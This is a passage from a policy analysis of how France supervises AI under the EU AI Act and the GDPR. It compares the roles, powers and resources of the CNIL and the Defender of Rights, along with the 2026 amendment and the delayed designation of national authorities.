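The checklist for developers has a similar limit. The CNIL describes it as a way to check that a system respects GDPR principles from the start, such as a clear purpose, data minimisation, security and transparency. The retail chain's software in the earlier example could meet all of these and still discriminate through its distance criterion. Good data protection can help expose such a problem, because the chain has to document what it collects and why, but someone still has to measure the outcomes.

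Denis sees a connection between the two fields. At the December 2025 hearing, she said that the CNIL's main concern with anti-fraud systems was to prevent purely automated decisions, which could lead to discrimination. She cited the Dutch benefits scandal, in which biased algorithms wrongly cast suspicion on people. Human review may catch some of these errors, but it is a weaker safeguard if the software selects whom to investigate, because officials then review only those people.

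### Technical capacity

The CNIL has more in-house technical expertise than the Defender, which seems to have no equivalent of the AI service. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Defender has about 250 staff at its headquarters, slightly fewer than the CNIL's total, and several hundred volunteer delegates who handle complaints locally.

The Defender relied on outside researchers for its inquiry into the platform for small online tasks. Outside researchers can be better specialists than a permanent team would have, but the Defender has to find them for each case. The Facebook case showed that the Defender doesn't always need to look inside a system, and for many of its cases a statistician with good data would be more useful than an engineer with the source code.

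The CNIL's advantage is also smaller than its legal powers suggest, because it has few people to analyse the programs and data it can demand. Its 2025 budget was €30.2 million, of which about €26 million went on pay. After unavoidable running costs, it had roughly €500,000 left for innovative projects. It gained six posts in 2025, none in the technology directorate, and no posts in 2026.

### An existing duty or a bid for a new one?

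Denis has defended the work as part of the CNIL's existing job. In her January 2024 answers to the Assemblée nationale, she wrote that, whatever role the CNIL received under the AI Act, it would certainly have to explain how the GDPR applied to AI, check compliance and handle complaints.

The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *French CNIL released an action plan for AI* that by announcing the AI service, the CNIL had confirmed "its wish to take charge of AI matters". The timing supports this reading, since the plan appeared a few days after a vote on the AI Act in the European Parliament. In its January 2023 announcement, the CNIL had also cited a 2022 study by the Conseil d'État that recommended giving the CNIL more resources and making it a national AI supervisor.

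According to Denis, in 2023 both the Senate and the Defender, then headed by Claire Hédon, supported the idea of a supervisory role for the CNIL, so the Defender doesn't appear to have seen this as a threat.

Both readings are probably right. Most of what the CNIL has produced applies the GDPR, and it would have received the complaints about OpenAI even without the AI Act. But the CNIL has also used this work to support its case for a larger role. Denis cited the AI service as proof of expertise at the December 2025 hearing. In the annual report, she said the new roles the government intends to give the CNIL recognise its efforts since 2023, but warned that guidance is no longer enough, because checking AI systems on the market against the AI Act is different from the CNIL's usual work.

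## Who supervises the AI Act in France?

France has not yet formally given the CNIL the market checks that Denis described. The EU's deadline for naming the bodies that enforce the AI Act was 2 August 2025, but by early December 2026 Parliament had passed no law naming them. Under a government plan from September 2025, the CNIL would supervise more uses of AI than any other body. The Defender has a narrower role under Article 77 of the Act, mainly concerning access to information.

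### Market surveillance

The AI Act's enforcement method comes from product safety law, under which national inspectors check goods such as toys and lifts and take dangerous ones off the market. Each EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority to check AI systems in a similar way.

This authority can demand the documentation for a high-risk system and the data the developer used to train and test it. It can ask for the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

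The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Each country must write the penalties into its own law and decide how far they apply to public bodies. France must therefore decide whether to exempt the State from these fines, as it does from the CNIL's fines under the GDPR.

Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its checks, but the Act doesn't entitle the person to a decision on their own case or to compensation.

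### Article 77

Article 77 covers public bodies that already enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including the ban on discrimination. France listed three: the CNIL, the Defender and the DGCCRF. The Act set a deadline of 2 November 2024 for these lists.

An Article 77 authority can obtain documents that the Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems, if it needs them for its work. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has infringed someone's rights, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and that authority must involve it closely. Article 77 gives it no power to order changes or impose fines.

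A market surveillance authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights must, in turn, inform the Article 77 authorities concerned and cooperate with them.

In the retail chain example, the Defender could use Article 77 to see the technical file kept by the company that sold the recruitment software. The Act requires this file to include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the company intends it to be used. If the file had no useful figures on applicants from poor neighbourhoods, the Defender could ask for a test. It can already demand information from companies under French law, but the test would give it access to technical staff, which it lacks.

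### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment affects how the Defender gets documents and the date from which those documents must exist.

Under the original Article 77, the Defender would have asked the company for documents and informed the market surveillance authority. The amendment makes that authority the intermediary. Under the European Commission's November 2025 proposal, a body such as the Defender would send the authority a reasoned request, and the authority would have to provide access, getting the documents from the company if necessary. The proposal also required the authority and these bodies to help each other.

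Sending the Defender's requests through another authority gives companies a single contact, but it makes the Defender depend on that authority's speed and goodwill. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (2026), lawmakers call on national authorities to avoid overlapping supervision and inconsistent interpretations. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to specify that the intermediary authority's role was purely administrative, so that it could not second-guess a request. France has not yet legally designated the authorities to which the Defender would send its requests. In the meantime, the Defender can still use its own powers under French law.

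The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring, education and access to benefits, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Sénat attributes the rush to postpone to delays in writing the technical standards that companies need. The European Parliament and Council also blame late preparations by national governments, so countries like France contributed to the delay.

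Until December 2027, a recruitment software company doesn't have to draw up most of the documents that the Defender could request. Software already on the market by that date will be exempt from these duties unless its developer later changes the design significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply.

### Early support for the CNIL

The best-known French case for a single supervisor is an August 2022 study by the Conseil d'État, which the CNIL later cited when it announced its AI service. The study proposed making the CNIL the national AI supervisor, which would have required it to encourage innovation as well as protect rights. The AI Act was still a draft at the time, and the study was mainly about the State's own use of AI, so it did not settle who should inspect medical devices or toys.

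Data protection authorities across the EU made a similar claim for themselves. They adopted the *Déclaration 3/2024 sur le rôle des autorités* (2024) through the European Data Protection Board on 16 July 2024, four days after the Act's publication. They pointed to their experience with AI, their independence and their practice of assessing risks to fundamental rights. Their view of their own suitability is not neutral, because they wanted the role.

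The Act partly supports data protection authorities' claim to this role. For high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes, countries must choose as supervisor either their data protection authority or a body that meets the same standard of independence. The European Data Protection Board recommended choosing the data protection authority for all these systems, and considering it for other high-risk uses that affect people's rights through their data. It also wanted data protection authorities to be the single point of contact for the public and for other countries, and said governments would have to give them more staff and money.

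### The September 2025 scheme

On 9 September 2025 the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for business policy, published a draft list of 17 market surveillance authorities. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on AI-Regulation.com, the CNIL would oversee 15 categories of AI use, the DGCCRF 14 and Arcom seven. The others would oversee between one and three each.

The CNIL would supervise ten of its 15 categories alone and share or divide the other five with another body. The main categories that affect individuals are listed below.

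| Use of AI | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and management of workers | CNIL |
| Education and training | CNIL for education, DGCCRF for vocational training |
| High-risk biometric systems, such as facial recognition | CNIL |
| Policing and border control | CNIL |
| Access to essential services, such as benefits and credit | CNIL, except for financial services offered by financial institutions, which go to the banking and insurance supervisor (ACPR) |
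| Justice | CNIL, except for systems used by judicial authorities, which go to the Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes |
| Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |
| Social scoring (prohibited) | CNIL and DGCCRF |
| Manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people (prohibited) | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot | DGCCRF and Arcom |

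The CNIL would also enforce the bans on inferring emotions at work or school, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images, and predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime. Most of the remaining bodies are ministry departments or specialist agencies that already check products, such as the medicines agency, which checks medical devices.

The DGCCRF would coordinate day-to-day work and act as France's single point of contact. The DGE would handle strategy and represent France on the AI Board, where EU governments coordinate how they apply the Act. The national cybersecurity agency and PEReN would give technical help to all the supervisors, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains.

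The government's draft scheme gave data protection authorities much of what they had asked for on high-risk uses, but kept coordination inside the economy ministry. It needed Parliament's approval.

### One lead authority or several?

The strongest argument for giving the CNIL the lead is its independence. No minister can tell the CNIL how to decide a case, whereas the DGCCRF and the DGE answer to the economy minister. The DGE also exists partly to help French businesses grow. If a promising French AI company were under investigation, its supervisor could face pressure to be lenient.

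In the scheme's defence, ministries already do much of Europe's product safety work, and the AI Act requires every market surveillance authority to act impartially. The government also kept most decisions about people's rights away from its own departments. The concern therefore applies more to the choice of priorities and France's position in Brussels than to recruitment software, which the CNIL would supervise alone.

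Which supervisor has the most relevant expertise depends on the AI system. The CNIL knows how organisations use personal data, but it has no particular experience of lifts or pressure equipment. A department that has inspected machines for decades would be a better judge of whether an AI component makes one dangerous. The supervisors could make up for some of these differences by pooling technical experts. *EU AI Act Implementation* points out that this would also help authorities with small budgets or recruitment difficulties. But none of the main supervisors specialises in discrimination, which is one of the chief risks in hiring and access to benefits.

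Both sides say their approach would be easier for companies. The EDPB argues that firms would benefit from one contact for AI and data protection. Supporters of sector regulators can reply that most firms would keep the regulator they already have. Each argument fits a different kind of business. A recruitment software company already deals with the CNIL, and a toy manufacturer with the DGCCRF. A company that sells a general chatbot could end up with the DGCCRF and Arcom for its duties to inform users, and the CNIL for personal data.

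The scheme's weakest point is overlap between the DGCCRF and Arcom, which would share responsibility for enforcing most of the bans and transparency duties in their fields, with neither having the final say in a disagreement. If an online service used a chatbot to push people with debts into expensive purchases, both could investigate under the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, while the CNIL examined how the company had identified its targets. The three authorities already have an agreement on sharing information under the Digital Services Act, which could serve as a model.

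The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) links the consistent application of the GDPR partly to the network of national data protection authorities. Under the AI Act, however, the supervisor of a given system may be an independent authority in one country and a ministry in another, so a common approach may be harder to reach.

Even under a single lead authority, supervision would still have been divided, because the Act generally leaves regulated products and financial services to the bodies that already supervise them. The realistic choice was whether the CNIL or the economy ministry would coordinate, and the CNIL had the better case on independence.

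### What the Defender wanted

In a 2022 opinion, the Defender and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, asked EU lawmakers to make non-discrimination a central aim of the AI Act and to define risk in terms of fundamental rights instead of product safety. They also called for regular checks of a system's effects on equality, before and after launch, and for accessible ways to complain.

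They asked for the new national supervisory authorities to be required to consult equality bodies, and for governments to fund the cooperation. These requests were compatible with a leading role for the CNIL, which Hédon supported in 2023.

EU lawmakers met these requests only in part. They kept the product safety model but gave equality bodies access to documents and tests. They also required market surveillance authorities to cooperate with these bodies when they find a risk to fundamental rights. But this duty applies only after an authority has chosen what to inspect and recognised the problem. An inspector who checks a recruitment system's security and paperwork may never compare its results for men and women, and so may have no reason to contact the Defender.

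The French scheme does not include the Defender. This isn't necessarily a rejection of the Defender's request, because the scheme lists market surveillance authorities. There are good reasons not to make the Defender one, since it has no experience of withdrawing products and no power to fine. But the government could have included a way for supervisors to consult it. Without one, the Defender's influence depends on the general duties in the Act and on whether seventeen other bodies are willing to involve it.

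### Two bills and no designation

The government first planned to include the scheme in a broad bill adapting French law to several EU texts. In an opinion on a 2025 draft, the telecoms regulator Arcep lists an article with national provisions for the AI Act. The government removed the provisions on designating authorities before it submitted the bill to Parliament in November 2025. It was short of time to transpose other EU laws, according to a report by the news site Contexte, cited by *EU AI Act Implementation*.

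The bill still named French authorities for other EU regulations, as the Sénat notes in its February 2026 summary. Parliament has not adopted even this reduced version, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* (3 December 2026).

The economy minister presented a second adaptation bill on 25 November 2026, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026*. Its 52 articles cover subjects ranging from foreign investment to environmental crime and the AI Act, and actuEL DJ describes its future as uncertain. Vie publique's official file, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, contains the bill and its supporting documents but no enacted law. Parliament can still change the bill, but has little time to consider it before the presidential election in spring 2027.

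The government has meanwhile created Ariane, a state authority for AI and digital systems. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems in public* describes it as a body that shapes how public institutions use AI and takes over from the State's former digital directorate. Ariane does not supervise companies under the AI Act.

### What can be enforced now

Parts of the AI Act already bind companies in France. The first prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content took effect on 2 August 2026 (Wery, 2026, *Intelligence artificielle*). New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, followed on 2 December.

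But no French body yet has a legal mandate to enforce these rules as a market surveillance authority. Someone who finds that a company has broken them has no designated authority to complain to. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, but it doesn't replace national inspectors in checking an employer's software.

French authorities can sometimes use older laws against conduct that the AI Act also covers. In October 2022 the CNIL fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million under the GDPR for collecting photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service. The AI Act now specifically bans building facial recognition databases by copying images indiscriminately. The DGCCRF can act against a business that misleads consumers, whether or not the business uses AI, and the Defender ruled on Facebook's job advertisements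 without relying on the AI Act.

These laws leave gaps. The GDPR covers only the processing of personal data, and consumer law doesn't protect a job applicant from an employer. Neither lets an authority withdraw an AI system simply because its developer skipped the tests that the AI Act requires.

The missing designations have had little effect on high-risk systems so far, because most of the duties don't apply until December 2027. A law passed in the first half of that year would give the CNIL several months to recruit and train inspectors. If Parliament takes longer, the duties will apply to recruitment software before anyone in France has the power to check it.
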